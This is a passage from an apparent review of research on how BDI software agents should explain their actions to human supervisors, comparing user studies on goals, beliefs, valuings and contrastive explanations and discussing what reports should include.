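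Winikoff and colleagues use a stricter preparatory link, which would exclude the bad answer because the cook can take out eggs without washing his hands. The pancake study tested only the simpler rule, so its low scores for next steps (2.0 and 1.8) are little evidence about the stricter link.

### Why the novices and the cooks disagreed

Harbers and colleagues noticed that instructors and cooks, who were familiar with the task, tended to prefer goals as explanations, while novices tended to prefer beliefs. They offer two possible explanations for this difference. The first draws on Malle's suggestion that beliefs are harder to infer than goals and more specific to the person who holds them. If so, novices would learn more from beliefs, and experts might not realise that trainees can work out the goals for themselves. The second is that experts pay more attention to the larger picture.

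The explanations have different consequences for supervisors, who are often experts in the job but know little about the agent's circumstances. For example, an accountant knows why a company pays its invoices but may not know that a supplier has just changed its bank details. If experts choose goals as reasons because they already know the relevant conditions, an agent should tell her about the new bank details, a condition she doesn't know about. If experts simply think in terms of larger goals, she might prefer to hear the goal even here, although she would need to know about the new bank details to stop a fraudulent payment.

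But expertise may not explain the disagreement at all. The novices' most lopsided results came from *one* and *if* actions, which the instructors never saw. If we count only *all* and *seq* actions, the novices chose the enabling condition 43% of the time and the instructors 24%. For *seq* actions alone, the figures are 34% and 28%, and both groups chose the parent goal most often. Most of the remaining difference comes from *all* actions, of which there were five in the house and three on the ship. The groups also chose from different options, and the instructors chose for trainees while the novices chose for themselves.

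The cooks' results conflict more directly with the novices', but the studies used different methods. The novices had to choose between reasons, which shows which one they liked best but not whether they thought it was good. The cooks rated reasons, and each saw only one kind, so the ten who rated conditions may have been stricter than the ten who rated goals. Comparisons within a row of the table avoid this problem because the same people gave all the scores. They confirm that the next step suited *all* actions much better than other actions. The cooks also found conditions no more useful for *one* actions (2.4) than for *seq* actions (2.8), so strict raters can't account for the whole conflict.

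The difference between the tasks might explain the result. Conditions at a fire vary and a mistake can kill someone, while a cook following a pancake recipe has less to find out. Each study had only three or four *one* actions, so a few uninteresting enabling conditions in the cooking study could have produced the result.

The participants may also have understood "why?" differently. Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer, in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Agent Behavior*, divide the question "Why did you perform this action?" into five, which they illustrate with someone who phones a friend:

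| Question | Possible answer | Closest label |
|---|---|---|
| What goal did you try to achieve? | I wanted to wish him a happy birthday | G+1 |
| Why do you want to achieve it? | He appreciates birthday calls | G+2, or a belief behind the goal |
| Why does this action achieve it? | Phoning someone lets you talk to them | None |
| Why did you do it at this time? | Today is his birthday | B+1 |
| Why did you do this and not something else? | I had no time to visit, or a call is more personal than an email | A failed condition, or a valuing |

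A novice who sees a firefighter do something unexpected may wonder why he did it at that moment, while a cook explaining a recipe may be thinking about what each step is for. If so, their preferences would differ because they were answering different questions. To find out whether expertise matters, researchers would have to ask experts and novices the same question about the same actions, which none of the three studies did. A supervisor can avoid some of the ambiguity by asking "why now?" or "what is this for?" instead of "why?".

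### Which reasons to report

This work produced two sets of guidelines. Harbers and colleagues based theirs on all three studies, while Broekens and colleagues based theirs mainly on the pancake study and called them hypotheses.

| Action | Harbers and colleagues | Broekens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Parent goal and enabling condition | A meaningful parent goal, usually with at least one other element |
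| Step in a fixed sequence | As default | Add the enabling condition |
| Choice among options | Enabling condition and the goal one level higher | Add the enabling condition and the parent goal's condition, or give the choice a meaningful subgoal |
| *all* action whose group is a step in a sequence | Add the next step | No separate rule |
| First action of a new phase | No separate rule | Parent goal and the parent goal's condition |

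The default is a reasonable compromise, since the parent goal and the enabling condition were the two strongest candidates overall. Harbers and colleagues say that all three studies support it, but this slightly overstates the evidence. For *all* actions on the ship, people preferred the higher goal to the parent goal and chose the condition only 13% of the time. In the kitchen, every score for a condition was below the midpoint.

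The rule for choices is based on an argument about the tree. In the shopping example, the parent goal would give "I cycle to the shop because I want to go to the shop", while the goal one level higher gives the more informative "because I want to buy ingredients". Winikoff drops choice goals from explanations for a similar reason. But the novices chose the higher goal for *one* actions only 8% of the time, the same as the parent goal, and the cooks never rated it. A higher goal doesn't help much if the person wants to know why the agent cycled instead of driving. The condition that the road was dry partly explains that choice, and a valuing might complete the explanation.

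The evidence for adding the next step is also weak. Among the cooks, the next step scored 3.4 and the parent goal 3.2, but different people gave the two scores. Among the novices, the next step received only 9% of the choices across all actions. But the novices could pick only one reason, and a reason few people would put first may still be a useful addition.

The default needs a separate rule for new phases because the condition for starting a phase belongs to the phase's goal. If the agent gave only B+1, someone who asked about the first action wouldn't hear that condition. Suppose a firefighter starts evacuating a house because the roof is unstable, and first sends a colleague upstairs. From the parent goal, an observer learns that he is evacuating the house, but she also needs to know about the roof. If she asks about the next step a minute later, he doesn't need to mention the roof again.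 The instructors chose the higher belief only once in 96 choices, but the study didn't look separately at actions that opened a phase.

### Building a tree that contains useful reasons

These rules help only if the tree contains good reasons. Harbers and colleagues describe a virtual job applicant who negotiates with a trainee playing the employer. The exercise teaches trainees to ask about the interests behind a demand, because knowing them can lead to a better deal. For instance, someone who needs money might accept a lower monthly salary if it came with a yearly bonus.

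In the first version of the applicant, the goals followed the stages of a negotiation. The applicant proposed a 40-hour week because it wanted to explore both sides' wishes about working hours, as part of exploring all their wishes. It accepted a good bid because it wanted to go through the bidding phase. The developers found these explanations useless and rebuilt the tree around the applicant's personal goals, without changing how it behaved. In the new version, it proposed 40 hours because it wanted to work no more than that, so that it would have time to prepare for a trip. It accepted a good bid because it wanted to travel round the world in a year.

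They judged the second version better "on face validity" but didn't test it with users. It probably teaches trainees more about interests, but it would need more care as a report to a supervisor. "I want time to prepare my trip" suggests that the agent would consider another arrangement that left it enough time, such as longer days and a free Friday. But the second version behaves like the first, so it might reject such an offer. A developer who adds a goal to make explanations more informative should check whether the agent responds when someone offers another way to achieve that goal.

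Harbers and colleagues also suggest improving the explanations of *all* and *seq* actions by adding background beliefs as conditions. The agent always holds these beliefs, so they never change its behaviour. For example, a virtual firefighter might close a door under the condition that fire needs oxygen. This may teach a trainee something new, and it tells a supervisor why the step makes sense in general, but the supervisor might wrongly think the agent checked the condition on this occasion.

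### What makes an action long

A two-second step and a two-hour phase seem to need different explanations, but an action can be "long" in three senses. It can take a lot of time, have many steps below it in the tree, or sit near the top, close to the overall goal, and so cover a large part of the plan. These often go together, but downloading a file can take an hour and still be a single step, while a program can complete a phase of 50 steps in under a second.

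None of the three studies tested length in any of these senses. *Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents* compared four ways of generating explanations, and in all three studies the researchers varied the action structure. They could not have compared actions by the number of steps below them, because an "action" in their trees by definition has no steps below it. Participants explained a character's individual actions and were not asked to explain a whole phase, such as searching the house, although a supervisor approving a plan would mostly see phases. Any advice about length therefore has to come from other sources.

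### The man at the pump

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe describes a man moving his arm up and down. This operates a pump, which fills the water tank of a house. Someone has poisoned the water, so he is also poisoning the people who live there. If we ask why he is moving his arm, he can say he is pumping. If we ask why he is pumping, he can say he is filling the tank. And if he means to kill the people in the house, he can say he is filling the tank to poison them. Anscombe argues that he is performing one action with four descriptions, each of which takes in more of the circumstances than the one before.

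In the example, the level of a description is independent of how long the action takes. At any moment, all four descriptions apply to the same arm movement, which takes about a second, but we learn more about what is at stake from the higher ones. A report that always gave the parent goal would explain the arm movement by the pumping. That explanation would be accurate, but a supervisor who read only that could let the poisoning continue.

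A report of the highest goal can still leave out a serious consequence. Anscombe also considers a man who knows about the poison but doesn't care, and pumps only to do his job and get paid. Poisoning the household isn't one of his goals, so he could truthfully report all of them without mentioning the people in the house. The navy instructors' suggestion helps here. If an action has serious consequences for others, the explanation should include their perspectives, even if those consequences aren't among the agent's goals.

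### How people choose a level

In the 1980s, the psychologists Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner studied which descriptions people use for their own actions. According to their action identification theory, people keep one description in mind and use it to guide what they do. If both a higher and a lower description are available, they tend to adopt the higher one. If they have trouble acting on it, they move to a lower one. Someone leaving for the office thinks of herself as going to work, but if the car won't start, she thinks about turning the key.

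In one of their experiments, people drank coffee from either ordinary cups or heavy, awkward ones. Those with ordinary cups tended to choose descriptions such as getting energy, while those with awkward cups preferred descriptions such as drinking or lifting a cup. They were also more open to a new high-level description. The experimenters suggested to some participants that drinking coffee makes people seek stimulation, and to others that it makes people avoid it. When participants later set the volume of some music, the suggestion had more influence on those with awkward cups.

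The theory fits the idea that experts see the larger picture because they can perform the details without much thought. The firefighting results support this idea only weakly. For *all* and *seq* actions, the instructors chose the higher goal in 28% of cases and the novices in 15%, but the gap narrows to 38% and 31% when we count only the cases in which they chose a goal. The theory also does little to explain the novices' preference for enabling conditions. It is about higher and lower descriptions of an action, such as leaving the house, whereas "The roof is unstable" is a reason for leaving it.

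Vallacher and Wegner thought that people tend to describe an action at a lower level when it takes a long time, just as they do when it is difficult, complex or unfamiliar. If so, a supervisor watching a two-hour phase might become more interested in its details as time passes, especially if something goes wrong. The coffee experiment also suggests that someone absorbed in the details of a long log may too readily accept an agent's summary of what they mean overall. Both points are extrapolations, because the theory is about people's own actions and a supervisor is reading about an agent's.

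### Two seconds and two hours

Suppose a supervisor asks an agent to move an online shop's customer records to a new server overnight. The agent's plan is as follows:

- Move the records to the new server (seq)
  - Copy the records (seq), given the belief that traffic will stay low until 5 a.m.
    - Block new orders, given the belief that orders placed during copying would be lost
    - Transfer the data
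    - Compare the two copies
  - Switch the website to the new server, given the belief that the copies match
  - Reopen orders

Blocking new orders takes two seconds. The whole copying phase takes two hours, most of it spent transferring the data.

If the supervisor asks why the agent wants to block orders, the answer based on the parent goal is "because I want to copy the records". She may not see why copying should stop the shop from selling anything. The enabling condition is that no orders arrive during copying, because they would be lost. She can also check this reason, since she may know that the shop's software can hold orders in a queue. The belief that orders would be lost is the kind of background belief that the overview recommends adding. The agent would block orders at this point in the sequence even without that belief, so the report includes it only if the programmer put it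 there.

The two-hour phase needs different reasons. The supervisor herself assigned the parent goal of moving the records to the new server, so she learns nothing from hearing it again. The condition explains why the agent wants to start now, and the next step is what it will do once the copying is done. The agent could report, "I want to copy the records now because traffic will stay low until 5 a.m., and then I will switch the website to the new server." She can then check whether two hours is enough and whether she wants the switch to happen while she is asleep.

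The cooks would probably not have liked this answer, since they rated next steps in a fixed sequence 1.8 on average. But they were judging what helps someone learn a recipe, not whether to let a plan go ahead. The case for giving the next step as the reason here depends on what the supervisor has to decide, and it has no direct experimental support.

Duration does not explain the difference between the two cases. Transferring the data also takes almost two hours, but it is a single step, and the supervisor hardly needs a reason for it once she has approved the copying. Switching the website takes two seconds, but customers will depend on the new server from then on, so she needs to know that the copies match, and probably how the agent compared them.

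Blocking orders also stops customers from buying anything for two hours. The agent doesn't aim at this, and no belief about it triggers the action, so a report that gives only the parent goal, enabling condition and next step would leave it out, even though it may be the first thing the supervisor would want to know.

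## How many reasons to give, and to whom

The navy instructors explained virtual characters' actions in their own words and could say as much as they liked, but 62 of their 88 explanations gave only one belief or goal, and the other 26 gave two. This fits Miller's conclusion that people pick out one or two causes. Winikoff's function, by contrast, returns six factors for fetching a staff card.

How much people say is only a rough guide to how much they want to hear, though. An instructor leaves out what a trainee can already see on the screen, but a supervisor may have only the report. To find out what readers want, researchers have shown them several explanations of the same action, each with a different mix of reasons.

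### Five explanations of a cup of coffee

Winikoff and colleagues recruited the 109 people in their coffee survey on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They divided them at random into three groups and told each group about a different choice of coffee. Everyone then ranked five explanations. The published examples suit an agent that got its coffee from Ann's office:

| Reasons | Example |
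|---|---|
| Valuing and belief | "This is the best possible coffee available; I had no money" |
| Abstract valuing | "This is the best possible coffee available" |
| Concrete valuing | "This coffee is better than the kitchen and cheaper than in the shop" |
| Beliefs | "I've no money; Ann was in her room" |
| Goal and enabling condition | "I wanted coffee; Ann was in her room" |

People preferred the valuing with a belief and the concrete valuing to the other three (p < 0.05 for each comparison). Two of the groups also preferred the valuing with a belief to the concrete valuing alone. The goal and enabling condition, which Harbers and colleagues recommend as the default, did worse than both.

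The abstract valuing usually came last, so including a valuing is not enough. The two successful explanations cover why the agent rejected both other options. One is that the kitchen's coffee is worse and the shop's is more expensive. The other is that this was the best coffee the agent could get without money. The beliefs explain why the agent didn't go to the shop, but not why it didn't use the free machine in the kitchen. The abstract valuing did better in the group whose agent had gone to the shop, where "the best possible coffee" was a good explanation by itself.

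### An unexpected bus ticket

The second survey included all the main kinds of reason. Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, asked people to imagine a phone assistant called SAM. It knows that its owner gets home by walking, cycling or taking the bus. One day it announces that it has just bought her a bus ticket. She usually walks or cycles, so she is surprised and presses a "please explain" button. Participants saw five answers in random order. Here they are in slightly simplified wording:

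| Reasons | SAM's explanation | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs, valuing, link and desire | No bicycle was available. Money was available. The bus is quicker than walking, and I believe speed matters most to you. I had to buy a ticket so that you could take the bus. I want you to be able to take the bus. | Middle |
| Beliefs and valuing | No bicycle was available. Money was available. The bus is quicker than walking, and I believe speed matters most to you. | Top |
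| Valuing | The bus is quicker than walking, and I believe speed matters most to you. | Middle |
| Beliefs | No bicycle was available. Money was available. | Bottom |
| Beliefs and desire | No bicycle was available. Money was available. I want you to be able to take the bus. | Bottom |

The "link" in the first version is preparatory. The survey's analysis of trust used answers from only 74 people, recruited mainly through universities and social media.

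Winikoff and Sidorenko estimated the effect of each kind of reason with a rank-ordered logit. This statistical model treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the favourite of the five explanations, then the favourite of the remaining four, and so on. The effect of a kind of reason is the factor by which it multiplies the odds that people will prefer an explanation containing it.

| Reason | Change in odds | Odds multiplied by |
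|---|---|---|
| Valuing | +1002.3% | 11.0 |
| Belief | +127% | 2.3 |
| Desire | +71.6% | 1.7 |
| Link | −68.65% | 0.3 |

According to these estimates, about 92% of people would rank an explanation that gives beliefs and a valuing above one that gives only beliefs. About 69% would rank it above one that gives only the valuing, and 65% above the full explanation. Adding a valuing to beliefs therefore made much more difference than any other change.

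The estimates for desires and links are less secure. Only two versions contain a desire, and one of them also contains the only link. Estimating the separate effect of a desire therefore depends on comparing the last two rows of the first table, whose rankings did not differ significantly. The version with the link was also the longest, so people may have disliked its length rather than the link. For this reason, Winikoff and Sidorenko do not recommend leaving links out. Their link was also obvious, since everyone knows what a bus ticket is for. People might be more interested in a less obvious link, such as a coffee machine needing a staff card.

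The survey also concluded that a single reason is too short. The favourite explanation was longer than the valuing or the beliefs alone, and the longest explanation did not come last. But the favourite is also the shortest version that explains why SAM ruled out both of the owner's usual ways home. It ruled out cycling because the bicycle was missing, and walking because of the valuing. If that is why people liked the explanation, the right number of reasons depends on how many alternatives the reader has in mind, and an agent that knows them can shorten its answer. Neither survey tested this directly.

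Both surveys concerned a choice between options, which is when valuings arise. A cook who washes his hands because the recipe always starts that way has no preference to report, so the surveys don't show what to add to an explanation of a routine step.

### A goal and a belief together

Neither survey included a goal on its own. *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition* (Kopecka, Such and Luck, 2024) compared goals, beliefs and combinations of the two in a survey of 468 people in the UK. Participants read about 28 actions by a household robot, each with one explanation, and rated from 1 to 7 how useful the explanation was for understanding the action. For example, the robot prepared a meal because of the belief that "It was close to a usual mealtime". As a baseline, some explanations only restated the action. Each person rated seven explanations of each kind, so the total for each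 kind could range from 7 to 49.

| Explanation | Median total | Per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and belief | 42 | 6.0 |
| Belief | 38 | 5.4 |
| Goal | 36 | 5.1 |
| Restatement of the action | 20 | 2.9 |

All the differences were significant (p < .001) except the one between beliefs and goals. The combination got the highest total, or tied for it, among 64% of participants. This supports the default of giving both, but the second reason added only about half a point to a typical rating. Participants also agreed much less on which reason was best than on restatements being useless. Kendall's W measures agreement from 0, when people's rankings have nothing in common, to 1, when they are identical. The published test results imply a W of 0.45 for all four kinds of explanation, but only 0.21 for the three that give a reason.

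In the bus survey, the combination of beliefs and a desire tied for last. This is compatible with the household study's results, because valuings were not an option in that study. Giving a goal and a belief may be better than giving either alone, yet still leave out what people most want to know about a choice.

Reading a second reason also took the participants very little effort, because they saw one explanation per page and had nothing else to do. A supervisor reviewing several hundred logged actions might prefer to see the second reason only when she asks for it.

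### Children and adults

Averages can hide differences between readers. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), a study of six explanations of algorithmic decisions, notes that research on what makes a good explanation has produced inconsistent results, and examines possible causes, including individual differences. However, a difference between groups justifies giving them different reports only if a different report is best for each group.

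Kaptein (2020), in *Explaining Robot Behaviour*, tested 19 children aged 8 to 11 and 19 parents at a camp for children with diabetes. A small humanoid robot described nine things it had done for a fictional boy, Jimmy, and offered two explanations of each, one giving a belief and the other a goal. For instance, it had told Jimmy to take dextrose during a hypo, an episode of low blood sugar. The belief was that Jimmy did not yet know how to correct his blood sugar, and the goal was to teach him to cope with hypos. Participants chose the explanation that better helped them understand each action.

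The median child chose the goal for six of the nine actions (66.7%) and the median adult for seven (77.8%). The difference was statistically significant (U = 112.5, p = .042), and the effect size was medium by convention (r = .33). A randomly chosen adult would have a stronger preference for goals than a randomly chosen child about 69% of the time, counting ties as half.

But both groups preferred goals, so a robot that can give only one reason should give its goal, whether to a child or an adult. The study did not let participants choose both reasons together. They sat in small groups, and although they were not allowed to confer, their answers may not have been fully independent. This matters because the result was close to the usual threshold of .05.

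### Cognitive style and background

Psychologists distinguish analytic thinkers, who focus on prominent objects and explain events by those objects' traits, from holistic thinkers, who attend to the whole scene and explain events by how people and their surroundings interact. Kopecka and colleagues had earlier found evidence that holistic thinkers prefer goals and analytic thinkers prefer beliefs, and that social background also affects preferences. They therefore recruited people from a range of backgrounds for the household study, but the published regressions cover only thinking styles and views of the robot.

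The clearest result for cognitive style was that people who scored higher on explaining events by interactions also had higher totals for combined explanations. Each additional point on that scale was associated with a total 0.64 points higher (p = .011). This effect is small on totals that run from 7 to 49, and it strengthens a preference that most participants already had.

People with a more positive attitude towards the robot gave higher ratings to every kind of explanation, including restatements, which rose by 1.56 points for each point of attitude. Restatements explain nothing, so usefulness ratings seem partly to measure how much people like the robot. To correct for this, Kopecka and colleagues subtracted each person's total for restatements from their other totals. After this adjustment, reasons seemed less useful to people who were anxious about the robot. Kopecka and colleagues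 suggest these people may not have wanted to engage with its reasoning. Beliefs and combined explanations also seemed less useful to people who attend to the whole scene.

In the unadjusted figures, the total for combined explanations fell by only 0.12 for each additional point on the attention scale, while the total for restatements rose by 1.09. Neither change was significant, but together they produce the adjusted effect of −1.20. Most of the effect of anxiety arises in the same way. This suggests a simpler interpretation, that these readers may have rated restatements more generously and reasons about the same as everyone else did. In any case, the median total for combined explanations was six points higher than for goals, and this lead shrinks by only about a third of a point for each additional point on the attention scale.

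General trust in technology also differs between readers. In the bus survey, it correlated moderately (0.46) with agreement that SAM was trustworthy because it could explain itself. Winikoff and Sidorenko were encouraged that the correlation was not stronger, since this leaves room for explanations to affect trust. But people answered this question only once, after reading all five explanations, so their answers cannot show whether any particular mix of reasons earned their trust.

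### Changing someone's mind

Abdulrahman, Richards and Bilgin (2021), in *Reason Explanation for Encouraging Behaviour Change Intention*, measured what people intended to do after an explanation. A virtual advisor called Sarah gave 91 university students three pieces of advice for reducing study stress. Her explanations cited the student's own beliefs or goals, because it was the student who would have to act. Students rated their intentions from 1 to 5 before and after the conversation. The average ratings rose as follows:

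| Reasons Sarah gave | Join a study group | Exercise | Meet new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's beliefs (33 people) | +0.52 | +0.45 | +0.42 |
| Student's goals (34 people) | +0.38 | +0.35 | +0.44 |
| Both (24 people) | +0.17 | +0.46 | +0.59 |

Every rise was significant except the 0.17 rise (p = .102). Abdulrahman and colleagues take this exception as support for their hypothesis that longer explanations weaken the intention to change. The evidence is thin, because the three groups' changes in intention did not differ significantly for any activity, and for the other two activities intention rose most on average with the combined explanation.

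They did find a difference among students aged 20 or under, for whom the combined explanation raised the intention to join a study group less than beliefs alone (p = .003) or goals alone (p = .005). But the median age of those who received the combined explanation was 28.5, so at most 12 of them were 20 or under. The researchers also tested for effects of gender, personality, stress, exams and academic ambition on three activities, and with so many comparisons a few are likely to look significant by chance. The combined conversation was also about 30% longer than the other two, so the students may have tired of the conversation rather than the explanation.

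In a longer study that Kaptein describes, children with diabetes used a support system for two and a half to three months and, more surprisingly, followed its task suggestions more often when it gave no explanation. Evidently, people can like explanations without being more likely to act on the advice. But neither liking explanations nor following advice is what an organisation needs from a supervisor, because a good report should sometimes make her refuse. A study that counts compliance as success would count that refusal as a failure.

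These results do not justify writing different reports for supervisors of different ages or thinking styles. The effects are small or uncertain, and none shows that a whole group needs a different kind of reason. An organisation would also have to test its supervisors' thinking styles to use the findings. A supervisor's knowledge of the job and the situation is probably a better guide, although the evidence on experts and novices is mixed too.

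### What the agent gave up

The surveys show that people like valuings, and supervisors can also use them to find preferences that need correcting. Suppose an agent has to send a contract to a client. One courier charges £40 and delivers the next day, while another charges £12 and takes four days. The agent books the first and reports that it wants to get the contract to the client and that the courier has a van free this afternoon. The supervisor can confirm both statements and still not learn that the agent spent an extra £28 to save three days. An agent that had the same goal and beliefs but cared most about price would have booked the other courier. If the client is on holiday until next week, the supervisor needs to correct the agent's preference for speed.

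Correcting a valuing can also affect more decisions than correcting a belief about one van. If the supervisor says that price matters more than speed when there is no deadline, the agent can apply this to later bookings too, provided it uses a stored ranking to choose.

The supervisor needs to know what made the first courier better. "I preferred the first courier" would not help her much, since she can see which one the agent booked. The program by Winikoff and colleagues gives a more useful kind of reason when it explains that it accepted poorer coffee because the coffee was cheaper and closer.

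Even the explanations people liked best omit part of the trade-off. The concrete valuing in the coffee survey includes the facts that Ann's coffee is better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's, but not that the shop's coffee is better than Ann's. SAM's explanation includes the fact that the bus is quicker than walking, but not that walking is free. "Money was available" shows the owner that she could afford the ticket, but doesn't present the price as a drawback. Survey participants only had to say which explanation they preferred, so the omission may not have bothered them.

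A supervisor needs to know both what the agent gained and what it gave up. Using a price and journey time invented for this example, SAM could have said: "There was no bicycle. The bus costs £2 and gets you home 20 minutes sooner than walking, and I assumed you would rather save the time." This is hardly longer than the explanation people ranked first, and it tells the owner about an assumption she can correct if she would rather walk.

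## Fitting the report to what the supervisor expected

If SAM's owner had expected to take the bus, she would hardly have needed an explanation for the ticket. An agent that knows what its supervisor expected can therefore shorten its report, or sometimes omit it. Researchers have developed three ways to do this: explaining why the agent chose one action instead of another, explaining only the actions likely to surprise the supervisor, and correcting the mistaken belief that makes a plan look wrong.

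### Why this instead of that?

According to Miller, most researchers on the subject hold that every why-question is contrastive. Someone who asks "why P?" means "why P rather than Q?", where Q, called the foil, is something that did not happen. For example, someone might ask, "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" If he expected her to leave it closed, "because she was hot" is a good answer. If he expected her to turn on the air conditioning, the answer is useless, because being hot would also explain turning on the air conditioning. He might also be wondering why she opened the door and not the window, or why Michael didn't open it.

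People tend to ask about events they find abnormal or unexpected, and the foil is then whatever they expected instead. A system that knows the foil can give a shorter answer. A full explanation of why a program labelled an image as a beetle would list all the features that beetles have. To explain why it chose "beetle" over "spider", the program only needs to mention that the animal has six legs.

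The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber think some why-questions have no foil and ask only about a plain fact, typically because the asker is curious how it fits into the world. A supervisor reading an agent's log might ask "why did you send this email?" with no alternative in mind. If the agent invented a foil for her, its answer could leave out what she wanted to know.

### A filter for reasons

Winikoff uses the foil as a filter. The agent starts with the full set of factors that explain action X, and removes those that do not help to explain why it did X instead of F:

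| Kind of factor | "Why X?" | "Why X instead of F?" |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | All goals above X, except those that only offer a choice | Only those that are not also above F |
| Pre-conditions | Those of X and of every earlier action | Only those of X |
| Conditions on the path | Those on X and on every node above it | Those on X and on nodes that are not also above F |
| Failed conditions of other options | From every choice above X | From choices that are not also above F, and from the choice where the paths to X and F part |
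| Valuings | From every choice above X | From the same choices as failed conditions |

A goal above both actions can't explain why the agent took one rather than the other, since it would have pursued that goal either way. Neither can a condition that applies to both paths. The choice where the paths split is also above both actions, but the filter keeps the factors from it because that is where the agent chose one path over the other.

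If the program checks its options in a set order, the filter narrows the failed conditions further, starting with the option that contains F and stopping before the one that contains X. The program would have ruled out any earlier options in either case.

Winikoff bases a different argument for dropping the pre-conditions of earlier actions on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which require speakers to be relevant and to give no more information than necessary. On this view, someone who asks about X implies that X is the first action she did not expect, so she needs no explanation of what came before. That is reasonable if she has followed the agent's work from the start, but a supervisor who opens a log at the payment step may not have read the earlier steps.

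### Six factors become two

Winikoff demonstrates the filter on the coffee agent's six reasons for getting its own card, with getting a colleague's card as the foil. The last column of the table shows his rules applied to another foil, going to the shop.

| Factor | Instead of a colleague's card | Instead of going to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| I wanted kitchen coffee | Removed | Kept |
| I had a card of my own | Kept | Kept |
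| A staff card was available | Removed | Kept |
| Ann was not in her office | Removed | Kept |
| I preferred my own card to a colleague's | Kept | Kept |
| I preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Removed | Kept |

For the first foil, the actual and expected paths diverge at the goal of getting a staff card. The agent would have wanted kitchen coffee whichever card it used, so the explanation omits the kitchen coffee goal, the condition on the kitchen plan, and everything about the choice between kitchen, office and shop. That leaves the short and sensible answer that the agent had its own card and preferred to use it.

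For the second foil, the paths diverge at the top of the tree, so the filter removes nothing, even though two of the six factors are irrelevant. Ann's absence explains why the agent did not go to her office, and the preference for its own card explains why it did not borrow one, but neither explains why it did not go to the shop. The filter keeps both factors because it selects whole choices without checking which rejected option the question is about.

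### When the supervisor does not name a foil

If someone simply asks "why did you do X?", the agent has to find the possible foils itself. Ideally, a valid foil is any action the agent could have done instead of X. To check this, the program would have to explore other ways the run could have gone. Winikoff uses a simpler test, which requires that the two actions lie under different options of the same choice and that each be a possible first action of its option. The agent then works out the contrastive answer for every valid foil and combines the answers, so it removes a factor only if it is irrelevant to all the foils.

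Getting one's own card has three valid foils under this test: getting a colleague's card, going to Ann's office and going to the shop. The answer for the shop contains all six factors, so the combined answer does too. In this case, the supervisor gets a shorter explanation only if she names the foil.

Going to the kitchen has no valid foil, because the agent always gets a card first. By the time it walks to the kitchen, it has already chosen the kitchen plan. The combined answer is therefore empty, and the agent would have to give the full explanation or point her to the earlier choice.

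The filter also works only if the foil is in the tree. Suppose a supervisor asks why an agent deleted some old customer records instead of archiving them. If the programmer never wrote a plan for archiving, the filter has nothing to compare with the deletion, even though "I have no way of archiving records" may be the most useful answer she could get.

To measure how much the filter shortens explanations, Winikoff generated 1,000 random goal-plan trees of at least 20 nodes, modelled on the size and shape of the pancake tree by Broekens and colleagues. He compared the full explanation with the contrastive one for each action and valid foil. Once the full explanation had more than about ten factors, the median contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same length, so the filter removed more as the full explanation grew. These results are for questions with a single, known foil. An answer that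 combines several foils is at least as long as the longest of the single-foil answers.

### Comparing two goals or two moments

Winikoff's filter compares an action with one that the agent could have done at the same point. Supervisors also ask about differences between things that both happened. Van Bouwel and Weber distinguish three kinds of contrast, which a supervisor of a purchasing agent might express like this:

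- Property: why did you pay this invoice by card instead of by bank transfer?
- Object: why did you pay this supplier but put the other one on hold?
- Time: why did you refuse this refund last week but grant it today?

Jasinski's (2022) master's thesis, *Geração de explicações contrastivas para seleção de objetivos em agentes BDI*, describes how to answer all three kinds of question about goal selection, the process by which a BDI agent decides which goals to pursue. In his case study, a cleaning robot answers questions such as why it is sweeping one spot but has not yet mopped another, and why it was replacing the mop at time 6 but not at time 2. The method compares the relevant entries in the agent's log and finds the conditions that explain the difference.

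Questions about objects and time would help a supervisor who suspects that an agent treats similar cases differently. But the method returns a set of possible explanations, and Jasinski left for later work how to choose one and present it to the user. He also did not test the explanations on people.

### A pancake robot and a rescue drone

Winikoff did test his in an online survey with 161 responses. He excluded 30 people who failed an attention check and 27 whose answers to two sets of questions about trust were inconsistent, which left 104. The second exclusion is a little awkward because trust was also one of the outcomes he wanted to compare.

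The survey assigned people at random to read full explanations, contrastive explanations or none, with about 35 in each group after the exclusions. Everyone read three scenarios about a pancake robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. At the end, all participants saw both explanations of each action and said which they preferred. Winikoff's supplement gives the wording, which the table shortens:

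| Action | Contrastive explanation | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Robot takes ingredients from the cupboard | All the ingredients are at home | Contrastive |
| Robot mixes by hand | It has no mixer | Contrastive |
| Robot flips the pancake with a spatula | It has a spatula | Full |
| Drone flies towards the charging station | It was not at the charging station | Full |
| Drone hands over supplies | It is with the responder and holding the supplies, which are not yet delivered | No significant preference |
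| Drone flies towards the depot | It is not holding the supplies and not at the depot | No significant preference |

The first four preferences were all significant (p < .01), two in each direction. Winikoff suggests that people disliked the spatula explanation because its foil was flipping the pancake by throwing it, which few people would have expected from a robot. The filter also removed the fact that the first side was ready, which most people would probably give as the reason for flipping a pancake. The charging scenario seems to have the same problems. Its foil was charging the battery, which the drone obviously couldn't do from a distance, and the filter removed the fact that the battery was low.

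People who read contrastive explanations reported more trust than those who read full ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median trust ratings were 3.5 and 3.0 for the pancake robot (p = .009), and 3.67 and 3.17 for the drone (p = .042). People who read contrastive explanations were also more confident that the robot had acted correctly in the first two scenarios (p = .005 and p = .040), and felt they understood it better in the second (p = .041). The groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the explanations' quality or level of detail.

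Some of these differences may be due to chance. Winikoff mentions a correction for multiple tests only for the comparisons against no explanation. If we apply a simple correction within each question, the differences in trust in the pancake robot and in confidence in the first scenario remain significant, but the other three do not.

The drone's full explanations also contained an error that could have lowered trust. In the last two scenarios, participants read that the drone had accepted a request to deliver supplies, but the full explanation gave its task as guiding the first responder. The contrastive explanations did not mention the task. Longer explanations have more room for such errors, which could count in favour of the filter. But the error makes the result weaker evidence that people trust an agent more when an accurate explanation is shorter.

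In all six scenarios, the system was meant to be acting correctly, so higher trust was a good result. The study does not show whether contrastive explanations would also make people trust an agent that is making a mistake.

### Is a full explanation worse than none?

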